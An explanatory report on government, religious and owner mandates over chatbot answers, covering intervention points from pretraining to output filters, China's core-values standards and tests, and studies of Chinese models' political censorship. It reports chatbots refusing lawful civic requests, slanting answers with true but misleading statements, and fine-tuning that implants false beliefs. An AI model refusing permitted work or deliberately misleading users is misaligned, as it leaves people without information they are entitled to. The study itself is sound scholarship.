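# State and Ideological Mandates on What Chatbots Must Treat as True

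## What it means to fix a chatbot's answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey in six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% of respondents in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and looking things up was the most common use. People now bring chatbots questions they once took to encyclopedias and search engines. As they do, governments, religious bodies and company owners have begun to specify what chatbots must affirm, deny or decline to discuss.

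A mandate is a rule from a state, a religious body or an owner that fixes how a chatbot must answer on some matter. Some mandates are content standards, which name the positions a model must take or avoid. Others are procedural standards, which govern what evidence a model should use and how much confidence and balance its answers should have, without listing the answers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, includes a procedural standard that Claude should be as certain as the evidence warrants, even where official scientific or government bodies take another position.

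The two types are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Somebody has to decide whether an answer met the procedural standard, and on a disputed matter that is hard to do without a view of the right answer. EFF (2026), a US digital-rights group, raised this objection when a federal agency proposed to police the accuracy of AI systems. It argued that an agency that decides which outputs are accurate enough is judging viewpoints.

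### Five places to intervene

In an invented example, a dam failed in the country of Velmar in 1974. Burial registers and court files indicate that about 3,000 people died. The government has always said 240, and it now requires chatbots to say the same. If a user asked how many people died, a model trained on the open internet, under no mandate, would probably answer "about 3,000" and perhaps add that the government disputes it. A developer who wants to comply can change that answer at five points.

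The earliest is the choice of text for pretraining, the first stage of training. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) explains to policymakers that the model acquires its general abilities by predicting next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples. It learns facts the same way. If the developer deletes every document that draws on the burial registers and keeps the official histories, the model answers "240" because it has learned no other figure. If the developer deletes every mention of the dam, the model may deny that the disaster happened or may invent a number.

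In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took the selection of training data to an extreme, though for the benefit of historians rather than censors. They trained a model only on English text from 1700 to 1913, then tested three versions of it on 1,168 later events. At most 0.6% of the answers had the substance right, and at most 0.1% had the right year as well. The team traced one version's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running series whose later volumes passed the date filter because the first volume predated the cutoff. The scores were low partly because the model was weak, as even the best version got only 6.2% of the events before 1913 fully right.

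Gaps made during pretraining are hard to fill by later training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, then tried to train the knowledge back in. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively trained a small model against medical text during pretraining. Restoring the knowledge then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. But both studies targeted whole technical fields. A single fact, such as a death toll, is much less to relearn, and a few documents might restore it.

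Retraining from scratch is very expensive, so mainly large companies and states can do it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) describes how some governments have bought or built national models. A sovereign model is one built or controlled within a single country so that it does not depend on foreign providers, though Russian law defines the term more narrowly. The user in Velmar cannot tell from the answer that the registers are missing.

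Fine-tuning comes next. It is further training on chosen examples or ratings that shapes how the model answers. In a common version, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Some developers replace most of the human ratings with written principles. In Velmar, the developer tells the raters to prefer "240", or adds a few thousand examples in which the chatbot declines to discuss the dam. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, may still encode the figure of 3,000. Ball and Hackemann rate such changes as persistent but shallower than those of pretraining, since further training or a cleverly worded question can get around them.

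That holds for ordinary fine-tuning, but a variant that imitates pretraining changes a model more thoroughly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write news articles, textbooks and papers from an imaginary world in which some false claim was true, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They fine-tuned a model on 40,000 such documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The fine-tuned model then used the false claims in loosely related work, such as code for a smart oven, and kept most of them through four rounds of argument with a second model. Claims that clash with basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, did not hold up as well. A false death toll for a half-forgotten flood is closer to the kind that lasted, and the user would again see only a fluent answer.

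A system prompt takes far less work. It is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation by the operator, the company running the service. For Velmar, one line is enough: "The 1974 dam failure killed 240 people; give no other figure." The operator can add or remove it in a minute. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how these instructions are layered. The model's developer writes the first layer, and a business that builds on the model adds another. Both take precedence over the user's message, and the user sees neither.

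The effect is correspondingly weak. Slocum and colleagues also tried system prompts, using the most convincing of 20 candidates for each false claim. The model used the claim in its work but often dropped it when a questioner argued back or told it to reason from first principles. A persistent user in Velmar might therefore get the chatbot to give the figure of 3,000. That weakness may not last. The follow-up study *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that after a special round of fine-tuning, false facts in a prompt perform nearly as well on some tests as facts trained in one at a time.

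*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) finds that companies differ widely in whether they disclose their chatbots' instructions, and that most system prompts remain hidden from users. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) reports that outsiders have reconstructed some of these prompts from running systems.

With retrieval, the operator supplies the model with documents from a chosen collection to answer from. If the collection holds only ministry publications, the chatbot in Velmar answers "240" and may cite the ministry. The model's training can pull the other way, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses the contest as a weighted sum. Each candidate answer gets the score

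λ × (support from training) + (1 − λ) × (support from the documents),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and varies with the question. The highest score wins. Suppose training favours 3,000 over 240 by 0.9 to 0.1, and the documents favour 240 by the same margin. The answer flips to 240 once λ drops below one half, and close to that point a small change in the documents or the wording of the question is enough. Which side usually prevails is unsettled: the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) sets studies in which models cling to their training beside others in which they follow the documents.

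Retrieval can also defeat a mandate. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when it appeared in a supplied document, so a search tool that reached a foreign archive could restore the 3,000 even to a model with cleaned pretraining text. A service that lists its sources shows users which documents it used, but not what the collection lacks.

The output filter comes last. It is separate software that blocks or replaces a model's answer. A filter in Velmar might look for the name of the dam near any number other than 240 and substitute a stock sentence. Sometimes the filter acts after the answer has begun to appear. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app began to type out an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then replaced it with an apology. If the filter runs before anything appears on the screen, the user sees only the apology.

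Filters and system prompts don't change the model itself, as pretraining and fine-tuning do. The difference matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A person who runs such a model at home doesn't get the operator's filter or system prompt, but the downloaded model still includes the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Four kinds of answer

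Under a mandate, the model or the service may refuse to answer. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use the wording of a refusal as a clue to its cause. An error message, or the same sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter outside the model, while a refusal worded differently each time suggests fine-tuning. They caution that outsiders often cannot establish intent. A refusal at least lets the user know to look elsewhere. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should make plain when it is not helping, though it may keep its reasons to itself.

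A slanted answer gives no such signal, because it omits, reframes or selects facts to fit a position without stating an outright falsehood. Every word of "The 1974 flood claimed lives across the valley, and the state rebuilt every village within two years" could be true, and a reader would still have no idea of the scale of the disaster. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, offers a useful measure, the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, which applies whether or not the individual statements are true. Psychologists call deliberately misleading people with true statements "paltering", and *JANUS* (2026) extends that research to language models.

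Slant is hard to detect because it requires first deciding what a fair answer would have included. Noels and colleagues compared models with one another, and counted an omission when one model left out something about a political figure that most of the others mentioned. The method scales well, but it misses anything that most models leave out.

Burial registers show that the statement "240 people died" is false. But a false answer alone does not show that a mandate was at work, because models also make things up without being told to. Noels and colleagues set aside 8.8% of about 156,000 answers as hallucinations (invented or unreliable content).

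The remaining kind is a statement attributed to a source, such as "the government of Velmar gives the figure as 240" or "the Church teaches that...". Such a statement can be true even when the claim it reports is false. In an example from Anthropic's constitution, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without claiming that tarot predicts the future, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of the practice itself. A religious or national chatbot can present a doctrine honestly by attributing it. But attribution can also be slanted, as when a chatbot gives "the official figure" and never mentions that there is another.

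### The instruments

Ball and Hackemann distinguish two kinds of actor with the power to fix chatbots' answers at scale. Companies that train models control them directly. States usually have to work through those companies, but they can use several legal instruments to compel them.

- Licensing makes a regulator's approval a condition of offering a service to the public. China's requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" works at this gate.
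- Certification has a designated body test a model against set criteria, and the certificate opens particular uses or markets. Russia has taken this path with its 2026 law on sovereign models.
- Government purchasing binds only those who want to sell to the state. US federal rules make truth-seeking and neutrality conditions of purchase, and a vendor can help to show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, as *Prompt Governance?* (2026) explains.
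- Deception law treats a slanted product as a broken promise to the customer. In July 2026 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed to apply it to companies that distort a model's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The word "undisclosed" matters, since a company that advertised its slant would be harder to accuse of deceit.
- Criminal speech law punishes particular statements, as French law does with Holocaust denial. Legislators wrote such laws with human speakers in mind.

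A company can set rules for its chatbot's answers without legislation. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic has its constitution. An owner can also order a new system prompt without going through a written policy. A written policy states what the company intends, and *From Bias to Positionality* notes that models do not always follow theirs.

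A mandate does not have to dictate which part of a chatbot a company changes. A regulator who examines only the answers will approve a crude filter as readily as a model pretrained on cleaned text, and a company under time pressure has good reason to choose the filter.

### True, false or neither

Suppose the government of Velmar falls, and its successor orders chatbots to give the toll as 3,000. The filter, the raters' instructions and the line in the system prompt stay the same except for the number. These methods work equally well whether the required statement is true or false. Only checking the number against the registers can settle that, so the accuracy of a required statement needs its own check, whatever one thinks of the authority that requires it.

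Even if a mandated answer is true when the order is issued, it can become false later. If archaeologists find another burial ground and the best estimate rises to 3,600, the required answer will be wrong until someone amends the order. A procedural standard that tied the answer to the evidence would let the chatbot give the new estimate. The case for fixing the answer anyway is strongest where the evidence is overwhelming and organised denial does real harm. Laws against Holocaust denial are usually defended on these grounds.

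Other mandates require statements that no register can confirm or refute. "The engineers of the dam deserve the nation's gratitude" is a value judgement, so calling it false or defending it as accurate misses the point. One can still ask who had the right to impose it, whether users know it was imposed, and whether the chatbot presents it as a fact or as somebody's view. Similarly, Ball and Hackemann test for misuse by asking whether a control violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest it. Their criteria do not include whether the mandated sentence is true.

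In practice the types are mixed. "Thanks to the state's heroic rescue, only 240 people died" contains a number that the registers show to be false, a causal claim that a historian could investigate, and praise, which is a matter of judgement. A reader who accepts or rejects the whole sentence will get at least one of these wrong.

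## China: the core-values rule and the tests that enforce it

China's rule on what chatbots may say is in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries of education and public security. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, among them prosperity, democracy, patriotism and integrity.

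The twelve core values are too abstract to give developers much guidance, but Article 4 also lists forbidden content. A chatbot may not incite subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system, endanger national security or interests, harm the nation's image, incite separatism, or undermine national unity and social stability. The list also bans promoting terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, and ends with "fake and harmful information".

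Other clauses of the article cover discrimination, intellectual property and personal rights such as privacy and reputation. The last clause requires providers to take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable, and Article 7 requires them to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The Measures therefore set a content standard and the beginnings of a procedural one.

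The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services that other businesses reach through a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public, so they don't prohibit a bank from running an unfiltered model for its own staff. Hong Kong, which has its own local model, counts as outside the mainland. Foreign chatbots that reach mainland users are covered. If one doesn't comply, Article 20 allows the regulator to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would mean blocking it.

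Article 9 gives a chatbot's provider the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so the provider, unlike a search engine's operator, cannot argue that somebody else wrote the material. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections. If it refuses to make them, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

### When a true answer breaks the rule

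Suppose Velmar, the invented country with the dam disaster, copied Article 4 word for word. A regulator could say that a chatbot had harmed the nation's image by giving the true death toll of 3,000, because Article 4 has no exception for true statements. But a chatbot that gave the official toll of 240 would be spreading false information. Article 4 bans both and has no rule for which ban takes priority.

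The wording favours protecting the national image over accuracy. It bans harming the national image outright, but only requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The ban on falsehood covers information that is both fake and harmful, so on a natural reading it might not cover a falsehood that flatters the state. A provider in Velmar would take less legal risk by leaving the figure of 3,000 out of the answer.

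A chatbot could do so without lying. It could refuse to answer, or give a slanted answer that describes the flood and the rescue but leaves out the toll, without breaking either ban. Article 4 does not make either option safer, but the technical standards make the slanted answer safer by limiting how often a chatbot may refuse.

### How the values become a test

The tests first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from SAC/TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, keeps the same pass rates and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The organisations that drafted it include companies that take the tests, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud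 and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Both documents break the law's general terms into 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and closely follow the bans in Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The remaining two, gross inaccuracy and uselessness, apply only to services with special safety needs, such as medical information.

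The standard lists "false and harmful information" among its eight core-values risks, so it treats spreading falsehoods as a violation of socialist values. It also covers accuracy separately, and there it calls for answers that agree with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Under the mainstream-perception criterion, a well-documented claim could count as inaccurate if most people in China reject it.

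The requirements begin with pretraining text. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, data supplier or public dataset, the developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", meaning any of the first 29 risks, the developer may not collect from that source. The developer must check again after collection, with the same limit. A developer could keep a foreign news site where 3% of pages contained such information, subject to later filtering, but would have to exclude a human-rights archive where 40% did, including its acceptable pages. Developers who use foreign text, which includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard gives no ratio.

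The developer then has to filter everything that remains, using keywords, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and manual spot checks. In a collection of a billion documents, a 98% pass rate still allows 20 million that contain a listed risk. The 2024 document also barred developers from training on any information that Chinese law requires networks to block, but the national standard dropped that clause. A compliant model may therefore have learned a lot of information that it is not supposed to repeat.

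For fine-tuning, developers must write separate rules for the human annotators who teach the model useful tasks and those who teach it to avoid the 31 risks. The rules for useful tasks must promote authenticity, accuracy and objectivity, which is not required of the safety rules. At least one reviewer must approve every safety example, while spot checks are enough for the useful-task examples.

The finished model then answers questions from banks that the developer has written. These are the pass marks for the data and the answers:

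| What the assessor checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items | 96% free of the risks |
| Training data, by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% free of the risks |
| Answers to general test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
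| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's own output, before any other processing. As the rule is written, a developer cannot pass by adding an output filter to an unchanged model.

A model can reach the 90% pass mark while giving forbidden answers to half the core-values questions it is asked. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 out of 2,000. If a developer keeps to that minimum, a draw of 1,000 questions will contain about 200 of them. A model that gave forbidden answers to 100 of those and clean answers to everything else would score 90%.

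There is no separate pass mark for accuracy. At least 50 questions must deal with false and harmful information, but otherwise the assessor only checks whether the developer's technical plans include measures to improve accuracy. If a company had to choose between candour and political safety, only political safety would affect its score.

### Why refusing everything fails

The bank of questions that a model must not refuse to answer covers thirteen subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. Nine concern China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", people honoured for dying for the country. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

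Suppose a cautious developer trains its chatbot to refuse anything about five of these subjects: the political system, the national image, ethnic groups, history and martyrs. Suppose too that it makes the bank as easy as the rules allow, with only 20 questions on each of the five and 400 harmless ones about festivals, rivers and the like. The chatbot will refuse 100 of the 500 questions. In a draw of 300 that comes to

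300 × (100 ÷ 500) = 60 refusals.

The limit is 5% of 300, or 15 refusals, so the chatbot fails by a wide margin. It would still fail if it refused only two subjects, since 40 questions out of 500 would produce about 24 refusals. If it refused only one, it would produce about 12 and pass in an average draw.

The same chatbot would do very well on the other tests. It could refuse all 300 of the questions that it must refuse, and its refusals would count in its favour in the general test, because "I can't discuss that" contains no incitement and no insult to the nation. If the standard had no limit on refusals, refusing would be the best strategy on every political subject. A frank chatbot fails the test of questions that it must refuse, because it may answer at most 15 of the 300.

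To pass, a chatbot has to discuss China's political system and history, and nine times out of ten it must do so without touching any of the listed risks. A user might ask how China chooses its president. A textbook-style answer describing the vote in the National People's Congress would pass. Adding that the ballot has only one candidate would be accurate and make the answer more informative, but an assessor might decide that it harmed the national image. The extra sentence can't improve the developer's test results and may hurt them. The limit on refusals thus makes a slanted answer more attractive than an honest refusal on any subject where a frank answer is risky, even though the limit appears to protect users.

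The strength of this pressure depends on the questions. Developers write their own question banks, so they can fill them with uncontroversial questions, such as "When did the Ming dynasty begin?", and have the chatbot stay silent on sensitive ones. The standard requires the banks to be "representative", but its detailed requirements cover subjects and numbers, not how sensitive the questions are. Much therefore depends on how closely officials examine the banks and what they ask in their own tests.

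### Filing and official testing

Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator added 133 filings in September and October. Another 955 applications that run on already filed models had completed a simpler registration with local offices. Applications already on the market must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

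*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes what companies must submit to get a licence, based on a May 2024 draft of the national standard and Chinese industry sources. The application includes the annotation rules, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Developers can hire an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders report that almost all run them themselves. Officials then get access to the model before its release and run their own tests, which may differ from those in the standard, so good results on a company's own tests are not enough to get a licence.

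The standard is "recommended", and Bit Wise notes that it is not legally binding. But NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, reports that provincial offices of the regulator often want higher scores than the standard sets. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% on forbidden questions instead of 95%. NetEase has an interest in making the requirements look hard to meet, but its advice makes sense given that companies cannot see the content of the official tests in advance.

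Enforcement seems weakest for training data. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies may train on forbidden text and conceal it, and Chinese lawyers said that the rules on the origin of data are hard to enforce. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba argued that regulators should control training data less, except to protect national security, personal information and trade secrets, and rely more on restricting output. If regulators agree, models will learn more from the open internet and developers will do more of the censoring afterwards. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says it is unclear how far companies will follow China's standards while they rush to release new models.

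The keyword list is the oldest of these tools. The standard recommends at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The developer should update the list weekly, so a newly sensitive subject can be added within a week without retraining the model. The question banks should be updated monthly.

Once a service is running, software checks both what users type and what the model answers. Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider who discovers illegal content to act promptly, for example by stopping the generation or removing the text. The provider must also correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. That duty gives companies a reason to check an answer while it is still appearing. DeepSeek's app did this, or something very similar, when it replaced its half-written account of the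 Tiananmen massacre with an apology. Bit Wise adds that services usually close the chat after a refusal, which makes it harder to try again with a cleverer question.

Users can also lose access. Under the 2024 SAC/TC260 document, providers were to take measures such as suspending service after three forbidden inputs in a row, or five in a day. The later national standard lets providers choose the number but requires them to announce the rule. It also requires models that run on a phone to include a keyword filter that updates itself whenever the phone goes online, and to keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 run on phones.

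### The government's reasons

Article 1 of the Measures lists three aims: the healthy development of the technology, national security and the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight and to supervising the industry in a "tolerant and cautious" way. The exemption for research and internal use fits that promise, as does the removal of a clause from the 2024 document that required companies to build only on base models filed with the regulator. According to Bit Wise, some had interpreted the clause as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama.

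Officials still present control of AI as a condition of its growth. In September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks so that the technology could develop in a healthy and orderly way (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

Much of the list would look familiar to regulators elsewhere. Of the 31 risks, 23 fall outside the core-values group, including discrimination, defamation and the misuse of personal information. Even the core-values group includes promoting terrorism, which few governments would defend in a chatbot. Chinese officials also have a case for holding chatbots to the same rules as websites. The 2024 document took its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from existing rules for online content, and a chatbot that ignored those rules could tell users what a Chinese website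 may not publish.

But the standard does not treat all the risks equally. The keyword list and the questions that a model must refuse cover only the core-values and discrimination groups. Bit Wise concludes from this that political censorship is the standard's top priority. The 2024 document also told developers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but the national standard omits that passage. Concern for public safety explains many of the bans, but it is a poor explanation for a rule against true statements that harm the nation's image.

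### Rules added since 2025

The largest addition concerns chatbots that imitate a person. Five government bodies published interim rules for them on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The main official reason has little to do with politics. The state news agency Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not real people. The rules require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, pop-up messages when a user shows signs of dependency, and intervention when a user is in extreme distress. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", but not to customer service, office work, education or research.

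Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, from protecting existing internet controls to addressing wider social harms. The older concern remains in Article 8, which, as Latham & Watkins summarise it, prohibits content that violates the core socialist values and adds "historical nihilism" to the forbidden categories. This is the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own version, especially of the revolution and its heroes. In Velmar, a provider would have some room to argue that an honest death toll did not breach the ban on harming the national image. A ban on historical nihilism would leave much less room, because contradicting the official history is itself the offence.

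The first draft of these rules, from December 2025, had also required training datasets to be "consistent with socialist core values" and to reflect traditional Chinese culture. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes this requirement as hard to turn into practical steps. Developers can meet the 5% limit by removing bad text, but the draft would have required the remaining text to express the right values.

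The Cyberspace Administration also wants to revise the general regulation on internet services, which dates from 2000. It published a draft on 3 July 2026 and took comments until 2 August. 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, describes a blacklist for serious offenders, whom regulators could restrict or bar from running internet services. If adopted, the blacklist would expose chatbot companies to a heavier penalty than the Interim Measures, under which they mainly risk the suspension of one service. The draft also requires security assessments for services that can influence public opinion and includes provisions on AI. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links that year's stricter enforcement to new rules for particular sectors and to requirements to label AI-generated content, which do not change what the content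 says.

All of these are regulations or standards, which rank below a law passed by the legislature. The technology site IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that the national planning agency said on 31 July 2026 that it would speed up work on an AI Law. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, again promised faster work on a comprehensive law, together with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

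No AI law was on its way to a vote either. On 4 November the leaders of the legislature's standing committee heard reports on the bills under deliberation and sent revised drafts to the full committee. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) lists drafts on Antarctica, water and cross-border corruption, and an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law. Wang's announcement, as Caixin reported it, did not mention what chatbots may say. Article 4 of the interim measures, which are more than three years old, still governs that.

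## How Chinese models answer politically sensitive questions

Outsiders cannot see the official tests given to Chinese models, but they can question the finished models. Several research teams and a US government agency have done so. They all found that Chinese models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics, dodge them or repeat the official line more than other models generally do, but the cause is harder to establish.

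Suppose a chatbot in Velmar never gives the figure of 3,000 for the dam disaster. The law may be the reason, but the model may instead have learned from newspapers that never printed the figure, or the company may have blocked the whole subject to be safe, without any official asking. Ordinary safety training could also cause the omission. Developers everywhere train models to refuse requests for malware or threats, and a model may then start refusing any question that looks dangerous.

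### What DeepSeek-R1 left out

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in February and March 2025. The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives material censored in China. The authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. The researchers asked the model, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's programming interface, to comment on each topic as a "social issue in China". For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, including the death of Queen Elizabeth II, the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and internet censorship in Iran.

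The team counted two types of censorship. In a hard refusal, the model returned neither reasoning nor an answer. This happened with 12 topics (1.9%): four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight a blank reply. In the other type, which they call semantic divergence, the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer did not. They looked for it with a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) ÷ (topic words in the reasoning).

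If the reasoning used four words from the topic and the answer used two of them, the score would be 50. A score of zero counted as censorship, and 72 topics (about 11%) scored zero. None of the 20 comparison topics produced either type.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Even if DeepSeek gave off-topic answers to 11% of all questions, regardless of subject, there would be about a one in ten chance of finding none in a set of 20. And because none of the comparison topics concerns China, they can't show whether DeepSeek avoids politically sensitive topics or Chinese topics in general. Comparing topics within the 646 is more informative. The 22 topics on technology and science and the 15 on the environment and rural life all concerned China, and none of them triggered censorship. The legal system, politics and history triggered it most. The off-topic answers mostly concerned criticism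 of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action.

To find subtler omissions, the team fed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. In answers about specific events, V3 used the word "transparency" on 52 topics where R1 did not, and "fact" or "evidence" on 58. In answers about general themes, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 on 49 topics and less often on 17. Qiu and colleagues interpret R1's more frequent use of "innovation" as a sign of propaganda, because the word is among the 500 most frequent in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

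The word counts are hard to interpret. V3 received reasoning rather than a question, and may have responded by reviewing that reasoning. The word most often missing from R1's answers was "review", and "objective", "dimension" and "suggestion" were also often missing. These are words people use to assess a text. The link to the *People's Daily* is also weak, because the newspaper's 500 most common words include ordinary ones such as "face" and "influence". R1 used "influence" more than V3 did on general themes and less on specific events.

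The error message probably came from a filter outside the model, such as the keyword list in China's national standard. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether training text, fine-tuning or filtering caused the off-topic answers. The model's reasoning mentioned the topic, but it could have copied those words from the question, so they don't prove that the model had the facts. Still, a model without the facts would be more likely to say something wrong about the topic than to change the subject. Giving six off-topic answers for every hard refusal would also suit a company whose licence depends on its chatbot not refusing too often.

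### The same petition in Canada and in China

A model that refuses many political requests may just be prone to refusing requests of any kind. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate political refusals from this general tendency. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models, which they left out of the main comparison between countries.

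For that comparison they took 58 harmful political requests, such as for help with rigging an election or staging a coup. They set these against 58 non-political requests of similar severity, on matters such as hacking and harassment. They matched the two sets as a whole, not request by request. Then they calculated a difference in differences from the English answers:

(Chinese models' refusal rate on political requests − their rate on the others) − (the same difference for US models).

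Chinese models' refusals were more concentrated on political requests than US models' refusals were. The refusal rate for political requests minus the rate for other requests was 18.4 percentage points higher for the Chinese models. As a hypothetical example of the calculation, if Chinese models refused 80% of political requests and 70% of others, and US models refused 60% and 65%, the result would be (80 − 70) − (60 − 65) = 15 percentage points.

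Eight models are too few to support a strong conclusion from that result. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and Liu and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of them. Seventeen of the 70 gave a result at least as large as the real division by country, which is a p-value of 0.243. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the real division would have needed one of the three largest results. Asking more questions would not remove this limit, because it comes from the number of models. The result also depended on two permissive American models. It fell to 16.8 points without GPT-4o, and to −0.9 without both GPT-4o and Gemini.

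The requests were not ideal for detecting Chinese law anyway, since a developer in any country might want its model to refuse to plan a coup. A second experiment came closer to the point. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen about lawful, non-violent politics, on 18 subjects such as the minimum wage, pension reform and online speech. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The models refused these shares of the English requests:

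| Models | Set in China | Set in another real country | Set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi supplied a practical plan when a user wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but declined and pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. A general tendency to refuse can't explain the difference, because the model and the task were the same. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of eight models, because it compares each model with itself.

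The Chinese models also refused more when a request involved organising other people. For requests that supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6% when the user wanted help with research or writing to 53.7% when the user wanted to mobilise others. For requests that opposed it, they rose from 41.7% to 65.7%. Organising a non-political community activity raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but cracked down on collective action. The models drew this distinction less sharply than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. Yet the three Chinese models that completed a labelling task correctly identified such requests as non-mobilising 95% of the time.

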